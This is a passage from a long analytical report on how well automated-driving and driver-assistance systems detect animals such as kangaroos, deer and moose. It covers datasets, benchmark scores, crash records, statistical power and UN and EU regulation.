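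nuImages, a related set of still pictures, also records whether an animal is off the ground. Dataset Ninja counts 222 animals on the ground and 33 off it, again without the test set. The attribute is there to mark animals that are flying, so the 33 are presumably birds. It is the right kind of label for a hopping kangaroo, and it is missing from most data sets, but 33 birds are very few examples for a network to learn from.

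### A recent score for ground animals

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and releases some of its recordings for research on automated driving. *Perception*, Waymo's description of the labels, lists boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, but not for animals. The 23 classes for individual lidar points don't include animals either. Only a set of 100,000 camera images, described in *Waymo Open Dataset* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), has labels for animals. Annotators assigned every pixel of these images one of 28 classes, including "ground animal" and "bird". They also gave vehicles and people, but not animals, individual identities that stay the same from one image to the next. The data therefore can't show whether software can follow an animal across the road.

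*Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026), which describes the leading entry on this benchmark, reports a score for each of the rare classes on 20 validation videos. The score is the *intersection over union*, which for ground animals is the number of pixels that both the software and the human labellers marked as animal, divided by the number that either marked as animal. Ground animals score 0.207, compared with 0.858 for cyclists. They make up 0.001% of the labelled pixels, or about 20 pixels in an average image of more than two million.

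A score of 0.207 could mean, at one extreme, that the software found only about a fifth of the animal pixels and marked nothing else as an animal. At the other extreme, it found all of them, but nearly four-fifths of the pixels it marked were something else. Either would be a poor result, although a car doesn't need an animal's whole outline to brake, and finding the front half of a cow would be enough.

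Birds fill even fewer pixels than ground animals but reach 0.552, so rarity alone doesn't explain the ground-animal score. Perhaps birds vary less in appearance, or the 20 videos contain so few ground animals that one or two failures largely determine the score. Yang's method gives the network extra training on pixels that an earlier version got wrong, which raised the score for birds by six percentage points but for ground animals by only one. The network was built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model whose training pictures very likely included many animals. This suggests that pretraining on pictures of animals isn't enough when the final stage of training contains almost no labelled ones.

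Researchers competing on this benchmark also have little reason to work on the problem. The overall score combines a tracking score with the average intersection over union across the 28 classes. If Yang's entry had missed every ground animal, that average would have dropped by only 0.7 percentage points, and the overall score by even less. Perfect results on ground animals would have raised the average by 2.8 points.

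### When the place changes

Adding the missing animals to the class list would solve only part of the problem, because detectors also get worse in unfamiliar places. Varma and colleagues trained a network on Cityscapes and tested it on pictures of Indian roads, using only the 16 classes that four data sets share. None of these classes is an animal. The average intersection over union was 76% on the Cityscapes test pictures and 34% on the Indian ones.

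For people, it fell from 81% to 30%, perhaps because the network also relied on the road, the light and the objects around them. The Indian pictures weren't impossibly hard, since a network trained on them scored 73% for people there. That network also scored 74% for people on Cityscapes, so the more varied Indian pictures seem to have prepared it better for a new place than the German ones did. (The Indian set also has twice as many finely labelled images, which may have helped.)

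The longest series of tests on animals in new places comes from camera traps, which biologists set up to photograph passing wildlife. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Networks trained on a few locations did poorly at others, and classification suffered more than detection. A fixed camera always has the same background, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular bush or slope, which doesn't help it at other locations.

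Most of the animals in that test belonged to species in the training data. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) proposed, as the next step, including regions with unseen species, meaning those with no labelled examples in the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added a new region whose species only partly overlapped with those in training, and concluded that the best methods of the time could not handle the change.

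Those networks are seven or eight years old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model can do. But researchers are still working on the problem. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a new model for recognising animals across continents and evaluates it on pictures from the African savanna (46 classes) and the American Southwest (16 classes).

### One class for every animal

Classification suffered more than detection, so biologists can use a separate model for each task. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, write that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically". They propose using a general detector to find animals of any species. Biologists in the new region then label a small set of local pictures to train a classifier that identifies the species of the detected animals. The detector became known as MegaDetector.

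Beery and colleagues show their detector, MegaDetector, finding animals from regions and species that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for cars, because a car doesn't need to know the species to brake. But a few successful pictures are fairly weak evidence, since they don't show how many animals the detector missed. Researchers' continued use of MegaDetector is somewhat better evidence, because biologists would probably have noticed if it regularly overlooked unfamiliar animals.

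WildIng's African pictures are cut-outs that MegaDetector produced, and the researchers kept only those showing a single animal with a confidence above 0.7. Animals that MegaDetector missed never entered the test, so the results can show how well a model names the animals MegaDetector found, but not how many animals were in the original pictures.

Having an "animal" class also doesn't make a detector general. A network trained only on deer and moose learns what deer and moose look like, and a kangaroo standing upright looks little like either. The general detector probably works on unseen species because its training pictures included many kinds of animal, some of which resemble the new ones. By that reasoning, a driving data set with one animal class would need many species in that class, and the 40 or so animals in nuScenes are unlikely to provide them.

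Camera traps are an easier setting in other ways too. Nearby movement usually triggers the camera, so an animal is often close to it and fills much of the frame. A false alarm takes a biologist only a second or two to dismiss.

### Missed, misnamed or misplaced

A detector trained without pictures of kangaroos can miss one, classify it as something else, or classify it correctly but get its position wrong. More varied training pictures should reduce missed detections, and a broader class should reduce misclassifications. Neither will necessarily fix a position error that occurs because the software calculates position as if the animal's feet were on the road.

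Whether a network misses an unfamiliar animal or misnames it can depend on little more than a setting. The network behind Yang's entry can produce its final answer in two ways. The first keeps only objects with a confidence of at least 0.8 and gives no class to pixels outside them. The second assigns every pixel one of the 28 classes. If an image showed an animal unlike any in the training data, the network would probably miss it with the first method and misname it with the second, even though it processes the image identically in both cases.

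Errors in position are harder to separate from misses, because a benchmark's rules may treat them the same. In nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, measured along the ground. Caesar and colleagues calculate average precision with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and take the mean.

Suppose the contest did score kangaroos, and a detector used flat-ground ranging. If a kangaroo were 40 m away with its feet 10 cm above the road, the detector would place it at 43 m, which is acceptable only under the 4 m limit. If its feet were 30 cm above the road, the detector would place it at 51 m. This would count as a missed kangaroo and a false alarm 11 m behind it, even though the detector had found the animal and named it correctly. An engineer who looked only at the final score might collect more pictures of kangaroos, which wouldn't fix the distance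 error.

COCO's usual test compares rectangles in the image and ignores distance, so a detector could place every animal at twice its true distance without lowering its score. The pixel scores for Waymo's images also ignore distance.

Measuring position errors on unseen species requires a test that records true distances and includes classes absent from training. *3D-MOOD* (2025) has such a test for single-camera detectors. The detector learns 11 of Argoverse 2's classes, including cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and must then find and locate objects from 12 others, such as strollers, bollards and school buses. None of the 12 is an animal, and "dog" was not among the 23 of 26 scored classes that occurred in the test pictures. No published test appears to measure how accurately a detector locates an animal of a species it wasn't trained on.

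### Animals as anomalies

Another approach is to have software find anything unusual, without naming it. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced two such tasks, with a public leaderboard. In the anomaly task, the software has to mark every object of a kind absent from its training data, anywhere in the picture. In the obstacle task, it has to mark everything in the way on the road ahead, familiar or not. Many methods start from the Cityscapes classes, which don't include cows, so a cow counts as an anomaly.

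Software can't misname an animal in either task, so both test more directly whether it misses one. But neither quite matches what a driver has to do. The obstacle task covers only the drivable area, which excludes a kangaroo on the verge until it hops onto the road. At 100 km/h, the driver may then have only a second or two to react. The anomaly task includes the verge, but it gives the kangaroo no priority over an odd piece of rubbish beside it. Neither task's score measures distance.

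*CODA* (2022) tested ordinary detectors on 1,500 selected real driving scenes, each with about four unusual objects, from more than 30 categories. It gives a dog crossing a street as an example of what detectors can't handle. Detectors trained on large driving data sets reached an average recall of at most 12.8%. This is very low, but the average also penalises rectangles that fit loosely, so some of the other objects may have been detected. A detector designed to report unknown objects also failed to find them reliably.

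CODA's result shows how much the detectors of 2022 depended on their class lists, but it is a poor guide to today's detectors. Some newer ones take a description in words instead of a fixed list, so a user can ask for kangaroos. CODA's main figure also combines animals with all its other unusual objects, so a much higher score today wouldn't show that detectors had become better at finding animals.

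### Simulated elephants

Engineers can simulate animals that are too rare to record. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes that respond to the simulated car's actions. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the weather or add other road users. Waymo's examples include encounters with an elephant, a lion and a Texas longhorn (a breed of cattle).

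Waymo adapted the model from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. That training is its main advantage over simulators built only from a company's own recordings. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, but mostly in American cities, where there are no elephants on the roads. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that data from real driving contain few rare and dangerous events.

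The announcement reports no test on real animals. To show that the simulations help, Waymo would have to train one version of its software with the generated animals and another without them, then compare the two on recordings of real animals. It may have done this privately. The Deakin team used far simpler simulated kangaroos, but did test its detector on real ones.

The generated lidar also needs checking. Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar points, but Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which has no lidar, so Waymo trained the model further to produce three-dimensional measurements. Engineers can compare its output for cars and pedestrians with millions of real lidar recordings, but they presumably have none of a lion. If the model treats everything as touching the ground, as some depth networks do, it could put a hopping kangaroo's lidar points too far away, and software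 trained on those points might learn the same mistake. There is no evidence that this happens, but nobody outside Waymo can rule it out from a few video clips.

Realistic movement is another problem. An elephant walking down a street looks convincing even if its gait is slightly wrong, but software that has to predict where a kangaroo will land could learn to predict incorrectly from a hop that looks right but has the wrong rhythm or height. Motion capture, which the Deakin team used, reduces this risk.

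Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data, which Waymo describes as its most realistic and factual kind of simulation. Its examples are drives through Norway, Arches National Park and Death Valley. For kangaroos, this may be more useful than a written prompt, because the video would show how a real animal moves, and Australian drivers often film kangaroos on the road. The model would still generate the lidar data, so someone would have to record at least a few hops with a camera and a real lidar side by side to check whether the distances are right.

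## Records of animal encounters from cars in use

Dashcams have recorded a few encounters between kangaroos and cars with driver assistance. In 2021 CleanTechnica, a clean-energy news site, described two involving Teslas on Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver remains responsible. In Jeff Johnson's video, a small kangaroo leaps into the middle of the road and pauses. The car stops completely, then sets off again after the kangaroo hops away. The other car, whose owner the article calls Daniel, did not stop in time, and the collision damaged a headlight.

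CleanTechnica presented the two cases as evidence on whether Autopilot could detect a kangaroo in mid-leap, a question Australians had been asking, but they don't really settle it. Johnson's kangaroo had landed and was standing still when the car stopped, so the software may have misjudged the distance during the leap and recovered afterwards. In Daniel's case, the software may have missed the kangaroo or misjudged its distance, or the animal may have jumped out too late for any driver to stop. Owners also choose which videos to post, and they have little reason to post one of a car slowing early for a distant kangaroo. One stop and one collision therefore don't show that Autopilot succeeds half the time.

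The Driven's *Tesla Model Y completes lap of Australia with 13,500 km of FSD* (2025) describes a much longer drive, in which Harald Murphy covered 13,577 km around the country in 11 days. He used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise at all times. Murphy estimated that it was on for more than 99.9% of the distance. The article doesn't mention the car hitting or avoiding any kangaroos or other animals.

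Murphy was unlikely to hit a kangaroo. The average Australian drives about 12,100 km a year, according to a Bureau of Statistics figure in CarSauce's *Tesla FSD Hits One Million Kilometres Driven Across Australia and New Zealand*. If 20 million vehicles each cover that distance, the total is about 240 billion km. Insurers' published figures suggest nearly 40,000 kangaroo claims a year. If there are twice as many collisions as claims, vehicles hit one kangaroo about every 3 million km.

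This guess could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the risk on an outback road at dusk is far above the average. But even at 20 times the average risk, a driver would expect only 0.09 collisions in a lap of Australia. If Murphy hit nothing, the lap is good evidence only against a system that hits a kangaroo about every 4,500 km, a rate hundreds of times worse than the average driver's.

### Tesla's first year in Australia and New Zealand

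Tesla has far more data. For the year to 16 September 2026, it compared 160 million km driven with the supervised system on and 2.4 billion km driven manually, in cars with active safety functions such as automatic emergency braking. *特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports one collision per 1.78 million km with the system and one per 1.07 million km without it, a reduction of 40%.

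Those rates imply about 90 collisions with the system on, compared with about 150 at the manual rate. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the published figures counts animal collisions separately, so the 90 could include thirty collisions with kangaroos or none. The figures also combine Australia with New Zealand, which has no wild kangaroos.

Many kangaroo strikes may not count as collisions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for European regulators, gives a crash that nearly sets off the airbags as its example of a low-severity collision. A two-tonne car that hits a 40 kg kangaroo at 100 km/h and carries it along slows by only about 2 km/h. Even a moose typically slows a car too little to set off the airbags. If Tesla used the same definition in Australia, a collision like Daniel's would probably be missing from both rates.

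For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles (10.2 million km) with Autopilot engaged, according to Fortune (2026). That is nearly six times the distance between crashes in the Australian figures. Different roads and traffic may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the two figures count different things.

Tesla's braking figures are also hard to interpret. Automatic emergency braking came on once per 17,432 km with the system and once per 5,989 km without it. Hard braking occurred once per 1,823 km with it and once per 180 km without it. For other traffic, less frequent braking of these kinds probably means that the car keeps a better distance. For kangaroos, the rate would fall if the system detected them early and slowed gently, but also if it never detected them and so never braked.

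The time of day when people use the system also matters, because drivers hit most kangaroos between dusk and dawn. Suppose that a car is ten times as likely to hit one per kilometre in those hours as in daylight, and that a quarter of manual driving happens then but only a tenth of driving with the system. If the daylight risk per kilometre is 1, the average risk is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25 for manual driving and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 for the system. The system would appear to cut kangaroo strikes by 42% even if it prevented none. These figures are hypothetical, and the bias could go the other way if tired drivers switch the system on for long drives home at night.

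Tesla acknowledges in its evidence for the European regulators that its fleet comparisons separate driving by class of road but do not control for time of day, lighting, weather or traffic. The published Australian figures do not appear to control for these either. The class of road also matters, because motorways and similar highways are more likely to have fences that keep animals out. In North America in 2025, these roads accounted for 63% of the distance driven with the system on, compared with 46% of the distance driven manually in cars with active safety functions.

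Tesla counts a crash against its driving system if the system was on at any moment in the five seconds before impact, according to 24 Канал's *Tesla випустила звіт про повністю автономне керування і вразила всіх результатами* (2026), which cites the Australian motoring site Drive. This rule is stricter than it had to be. If a driver sees a kangaroo 100 m ahead at 100 km/h, takes over from the system and still hits the animal, the crash counts against the system. But if the driver takes over and misses the kangaroo, the collision figures don't record the system's failure. The figures measure how well driver and system do together, which is the right measure for road safety but a poor one for detection.

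### A hundred days in Queensland

*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports that University of Queensland researchers recorded more than 500 safety-critical events in just over 100 days of daily driving in a Tesla Model Y with the supervised system. They counted an event if the driver had to intervene or if it revealed an important limitation. They had to intervene at least once on every trip.

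Murphy's lap seems to contradict this because Murphy measured the share of the distance driven with the system on, mostly on long country highways. Zheng counted whole trips, and most of the problems in the article are urban, such as school zones, roundabouts and merging lanes.

The article does not mention animals, but the team's public archive, Zheng's *First-hand Reports*, does. It lists 64 events from February to April 2026, including things the car did well. Two involve animals, but none involves a kangaroo. The car slowed almost to a stop for a puppy running beside the road, and it responded patiently to a confused ibis, a large wading bird. The archive labels 62 of the 64 events as suburban, and only one entry mentions a dark evening. If the team drove as far as the average Australian, it covered about 3,300 km in 100 days and could expect about 0.001 kangaroo strikes, so the absence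 of kangaroos is almost no evidence about the system's performance.

Two other entries may be more relevant to kangaroos than the one about the puppy. In one, with the system off, the car's display showed a vehicle ahead but not the mostly grey trailer it was towing, which blended into the road in the shadow of a bridge. In the other, the front camera seemed to miss a car that had stopped in the shade of some trees. A grey kangaroo at the edge of the bush at dusk also has little contrast with its background, and it is smaller than a car or a trailer. But these are only two cases, and Zheng had to infer from the display and the video what the software had missed.

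### Deer on American roads

In October 2024, a Tesla owner in the United States posted a video of their car hitting a deer at night, reportedly with Tesla's supervised driving system on. According to The Drive, the highway was clearly marked and had few other cars, and the headlights seemed to light the deer well enough. The car did not brake before the impact or stop after it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self Driving” Drives Through Small Deer* (2024) reports that the owner was particularly surprised because the car made about a dozen false stops a day. If that is accurate, the software had poor precision and also missed a real animal.

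It is hard to judge whether an attentive driver would have avoided the deer. The owner, who was responsible for watching the road, doesn't appear to have braked either. But a person driving without assistance would very likely have noticed the impact and stopped.

CleanTechnica also quotes Dan O'Dowd, a critic of Tesla, who argued that the car could run over a small child because the deer was about the same size. The comparison is weaker than it looks because driving data sets contain many labelled pedestrians and hardly any deer, so a detector may recognise a child and miss a deer of the same size. The argument would be stronger if Tesla's software relied mainly on detecting obstacles of any kind, since a missed deer would then mean that this general ability had failed.

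OECD's *Tesla FSD Fails to Detect Deer, Raises Safety Concerns* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as harm caused by a malfunction. The entry consists of news articles about the same video, so it adds no independent evidence.

Other owners have reported that the software did detect animals. A video from Tesla's early test release shows it detecting and avoiding a deer crossing the road at night. In InsideEVs' *‘Neck Still Hurts’*, Ethan Steury says the supervised system spotted a deer while he was looking at his phone. His account suggests that the car did better than a distracted driver would have, but he wasn't watching the road, so he can't reliably say whether an attentive driver would have reacted sooner.

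A rough calculation shows how few of these encounters become public. State Farm estimates 1.6 million animal claims a year, and Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles in that time, or about 2 million miles per claim. Tesla's page for the European regulators lists 1.9 billion miles driven with the supervised system in North America in 2025, in cars with its latest hardware. At the national rate, those cars would have had about 900 animal collisions. Even if the system prevented nine in ten, about 90 would remain. Only a few reach the press, so the number of videos does not show how often the system fails.

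Official records leave out most of these collisions too. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, but for driver assistance they only have to report serious ones, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or deploy an airbag. A deer strike that only dents the bonnet doesn't qualify. The reports that companies file can also be uninformative. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deaths in NHTSA's data and questioned how much the public can learn from records with so much blacked out.

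### Waymo's dogs and cats

No human has to watch the road in Waymo's automated taxis, and NHTSA requires reports of much less serious collisions for them than for cars whose drivers must. The agency recorded at least 14 animal collisions involving the taxis between 2021 and the start of December 2025. Fortune puts Waymo's driverless distance at over 127 million miles (204 million km), which gives roughly one recorded animal collision per 9 million miles, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same period.

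This rate can't be compared with the rate for human drivers, because people who hit a cat seldom report it. It also can't be compared with claims for deer collisions, since Waymo drives mostly in cities. Fortune reports that Waymo has cut injury crashes by 80% and serious-injury crashes by 91%, but those figures cover only injuries to people.

NHTSA's reports include the company's short account of what happened, with exact dates and street names removed. The website Platform Aeronaut republishes them. They include six collisions with pets in San Francisco, and from the accounts, some seem much more avoidable than others.

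In May 2023, a small dog ran into the street in front of a Waymo travelling at 23 mph (37 km/h), according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-5762*. Guzman (2023) reported in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* that Waymo had confirmed the dog's death. A test driver who could intervene was in the driver's seat.

At 37 km/h, a car that reacts almost instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 7 m to stop. A person with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds needs 19 m. If the dog came into view between 7 and 19 m ahead, only a computer could have stopped in time. If it was closer than 7 m, neither could. The report does not give this distance, which would be the most useful figure to have.

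Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* describes a collision that looks hard for anyone to avoid. At 11:18 pm in June 2026, a dog came out from between two parked cars. The Waymo had detected it and was already slowing and moving left, but the dog kept crossing. By contrast, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9177* describes a small dog lying in the road, apparently already hit by another vehicle. The Waymo was travelling at 31 mph (50 km/h) at 10:12 on an October morning in 2024. An attentive driver with a clear view would probably have seen the dog, although the vehicle in front may have hidden it until late. A dog lying down also has an unusual outline for a detector trained on dogs on their feet.

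Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* concerns a cat in October 2025, apparently KitKat, a shop cat whose death made national news. The car had stopped at the kerb to pick up passengers. As they got in, the cat walked up from the pavement and sat partly under the front right corner, and a pedestrian approached. Waymo said, in a public statement quoted by The Independent, that the cat "darted under our vehicle", but the report describes a slower sequence than that suggests. A person in the driver's seat couldn't have seen a cat under the corner of the car either, but might have noticed it arriving or wondered what the pedestrian was doing. The system would have had to keep track of the cat after its sensors could no longer detect it.

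A few weeks later, a Waymo with a family inside hit a dog. This is probably the collision in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270*, in which a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) struck a "domestic animal" in its lane at 8:17 pm in November 2025. Futurism quotes a passenger who first wrote that an average driver would have braked hard, but then became unsure whether a human would have avoided the dog. The passenger did think a human would have responded differently to the bump and a car full of screaming people.

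According to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the passenger wrote that the car kept going. The city's animal control agency heard about the collision only the next day, and reports that a vet had put the dog down were unconfirmed. As with the Tesla that drove on after hitting a deer, a car that fails to detect an animal may also fail to register the collision.

Counting such cases is complicated because a search can miss some and include others that are irrelevant. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8632*, about a dog in August 2024, is a revised version in which Waymo updated the field for what the car hit to show an animal. A search of the first version would have missed it. Kinship's *Waymo Hits San Francisco Dog Weeks After Killing Beloved Bodega Cat* includes a January 2025 crash between several cars, one of them a Waymo, that killed a man and his dog but has little to do with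 detecting animals.

California requires companies that test automated cars there to report to the state any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, used a collection of mostly Californian reports, initially 588, to classify the causes of crashes. Their first sample clustered around a few common causes, so they added cases from news headlines and personal experience. Animals are likely to be among the rare causes that such records barely cover.

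All six reports involve pets on city streets, at speeds up to 50 km/h. According to Zheng, Waymo is considering taxis in Australia, but these cases don't help much in predicting how its cars would handle a kangaroo at 100 km/h.

### How much driving it takes to detect a halving

To test whether a system halves the number of kangaroos its cars hit, a carmaker needs records covering roughly the distance over which the cars would hit 25 kangaroos on average without it. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so if the system made no difference, the cars would hit 15 or fewer kangaroos over that distance only about 2% of the time. If the system halved the risk, the average would fall to 12.5, and the cars would hit 15 or fewer about 80% of the time.

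The table applies this to the rough rates above. The moose figures are based on Swedish totals of about 6,000 collisions and five deaths, and on an assumed 80 billion km of driving a year in Sweden.

| What the system should halve | One event per | Distance needed with the system on |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo strikes, Australia | 3 million km | 75 million km |
| Animal claims, United States | 3.3 million km | 83 million km |
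| Moose collisions, Sweden | 13 million km | 330 million km |
| Deaths in moose collisions, Sweden | 16 billion km | 400 billion km |

Comparing deaths is impractical because it would take 400 billion km of driving, equal to five years of all the driving in Sweden. A large fleet could drive far enough to compare strikes. About 6,200 average Australian cars would cover 75 million km in a year, and Tesla owners covered more than twice that with the system on in its first year, but a count of kangaroo encounters is missing.

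The calculation assumes that the carmaker already knows the strike rate without the system. Tesla's 2.4 billion km of manual driving would be enough to estimate that rate well, but a company that had to compare two fleets of equal size would need nearly twice the distance for each. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of driving happen on similar roads at similar hours. Tesla could limit the comparison to country driving between dusk and dawn, which would exclude most of the distance but relatively few of the strikes.

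European data provide even less evidence of whether Tesla's FSD Supervised can detect moose. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports 65 million km of driving in the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania. Even at Sweden's rate of moose collisions, cars would hit only about five moose over that distance, and the Netherlands and Belgium have no wild moose. Before the launch, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles (1.3 million km) in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system, but they would have been unlikely to hit a moose over that distance whether or not the system could detect one.

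### What insurers could find out

Insurers already record which cars hit animals, so they could compare claims for the same model with and without automatic emergency braking or night vision. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison for either function. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, has only suggested that systems that brake for pedestrians may also prevent some animal strikes.

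At one strike per 3 million km, about one in 250 cars driven an average distance hits a kangaroo each year. If an insurer had 100,000 cars with the function and 100,000 without it, and the function had no effect, each group would have about 400 strikes a year. That is enough to detect a reduction of around 20%. Some drivers don't claim for minor damage, but this matters little if such drivers are equally common in both groups.

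Choosing the two groups would be harder. Night vision has mostly been an expensive option, and people who pay for it may drive more on dark country roads, so their cars could hit more animals even if it works. Automatic emergency braking is easier to study where a carmaker made it standard from one model year to the next, because the buyers didn't choose it. But insurers usually know only that a car has the function, not whether it was on or braked. They would also need to look at claims for hitting trees and other cars, since a driver who swerves round a kangaroo may never make an animal claim.

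## Whether a requirement to detect animals can be written without a list

A regulator can require cars to detect animals without naming any species, and the United Nations' new rules on automated driving come close to doing so. Testing whether a car meets the requirement is much harder, because someone has to choose which animals to test it with. If the test includes only moose, deer and horses, a car could pass and still fail to detect a kangaroo.

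### What the rules and tests cover

The main rules for driver assistance largely leave out animals. The UN rule for automatic emergency braking, Regulation 152, covers braking for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the experts working on it met in September 2026 to discuss pedestrians at night and plan to add night-time scenarios with artificial lighting. Better braking for pedestrians at night might also help with some animals, though less so if "artificial lighting" means street lamps, since most roads through moose country have none. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, tests automatic braking with dummy vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and doesn't appear to have an animal test.

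Without a common test, carmakers choose their own lists. Polestar and Volvo name the elk and the horse, while the list for Mercedes also included camels and wild boar. According to Polestar's manual, the function is also limited with people, and can detect a cyclist only if the rider is an adult on a bicycle designed for adults.

Automated driving has more detailed rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves within a fixed area or along a fixed route. Its original text is rather inconsistent about animals.

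| | In the list of objects to detect? | Example events | Example response | Collision the vehicle must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Yes | Crossing, walking beside the road | Yield, slow down, stop | At up to 60 km/h, if the person is in plain view and crosses at 5 km/h or less |
| Cyclist | Yes | Crossing, riding in or beside the lane | Yield, slow down, stop | The same, if the cyclist crosses at 15 km/h or less |
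| Debris | Yes | Lying in the lane | None | No figures |
| Animal | No | Standing in the lane, moving into it, in the next lane, on the shoulder | None | No figures |

The list of objects is explicitly open-ended, so leaving animals out doesn't exempt them. Manufacturers also have to work out scenarios for reasonably foreseeable dangers wherever the vehicle will operate, and a moose on a Swedish road is certainly foreseeable. But the figures for pedestrians and cyclists would be little help even if the Commission extended them to animals. Ydenius and colleagues' moose, at 15 km/h, is right at the limit for cyclists, and some of the kangaroos that Kram and Dawson filmed hopped at more than twice that speed. (The Commission has since changed parts of the regulation, including the annex with the scenarios, through European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).)

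The 2022 text also suggests an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which would hardly constrain moose detection. About five people die in moose collisions in Sweden each year. If Swedes drive 80 billion km a year at an average of 50 km/h, they spend 1.6 billion hours on the road, which works out to one such death per 320 million hours. A system ten times worse than human drivers at avoiding fatal moose collisions would still cause deaths at only about a third of the permitted rate.

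In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts, each for a different group of countries. One text, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in its group object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

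Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft contains a general duty to detect and respond to relevant objects, but no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An annex to the draft does list animal behaviours, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

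In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how technology affects animals, proposed going further and counting animals as "other road users". Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision.

There are similar proposals for the official guidance on the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one in which "other road user" includes children and animals, on the grounds that neither can be expected to respond predictably to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a proposal to add both to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle, as the cat in San Francisco was, and another to name animals in the example test scenarios. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance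 and Interpretation document* (2026), but it is unclear whether the final text will include any of these changes.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, limits automated lane keeping to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, according to the legal database Lexploria. The ban does not keep deer out, although many such roads have fences.

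Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets the general standard that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Road Traffic Act 1988 does list animals, and requires a driver to stop after injuring a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog, but not a cat or a deer. That list suits a law mainly about finding the owner, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to brake.

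Australia belongs to the UN agreement behind Regulation 185 but does not issue type approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A car could therefore arrive there with an approval from a European authority that has never had to consider kangaroos. The framework that Australia's National Transport Commission published in 2022 would put a general safety duty on the company behind an automated system, and that duty could cover kangaroos even if the approval did not.

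Two international standards help engineers work out what such general duties mean for a particular car. ISO 34503 sets out how to describe the conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise a kangaroo. An engineer who follows both and plans to sell in Australia should end up considering kangaroos, but neither standard sets a minimum recall for detecting them.

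### Why passing a test may not be enough

The argument against testing with one market's animals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test needs example animals.
2. The examples come from some market, usually the one where the engineers or regulators work.
3. A system can pass by relying on features that those animals share, such as four legs on the ground and a slow walk.
4. So passing does not show that the system detects animals in general.

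A test needs examples, and so does a safety case, because its evidence has to include tests. These examples often come from one market, but they don't have to. Autoliv filmed animals on five continents, and the Deakin team simulated its kangaroos.

Networks can rely on accidental features, as van Dijk and de Croon's experiments and the camera-trap tests showed. But a system that could have passed by relying on such features may not have done so. Beery and colleagues' detector, for instance, had evidently learned something broader than a few familiar outlines.

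Suppose a car has passed a test that used only moose and horses, all walking and seen from the side. The table shows how we might expect it to respond in five other cases. These are predictions based on the earlier evidence, not test results.

| Case | Four legs on the ground? | Slow walk? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping kangaroo | No | No | May miss it or misjudge its distance |
| Walking ostrich | No, two | Yes | May not recognise it, but should place it correctly if it does |
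| Galloping moose | Not all the time | No | May recognise it but react late |
| Walking camel | Yes | Yes | Probably detects it |
| Walking horse with a rider | Yes | Yes | Probably detects something, perhaps under the wrong name |

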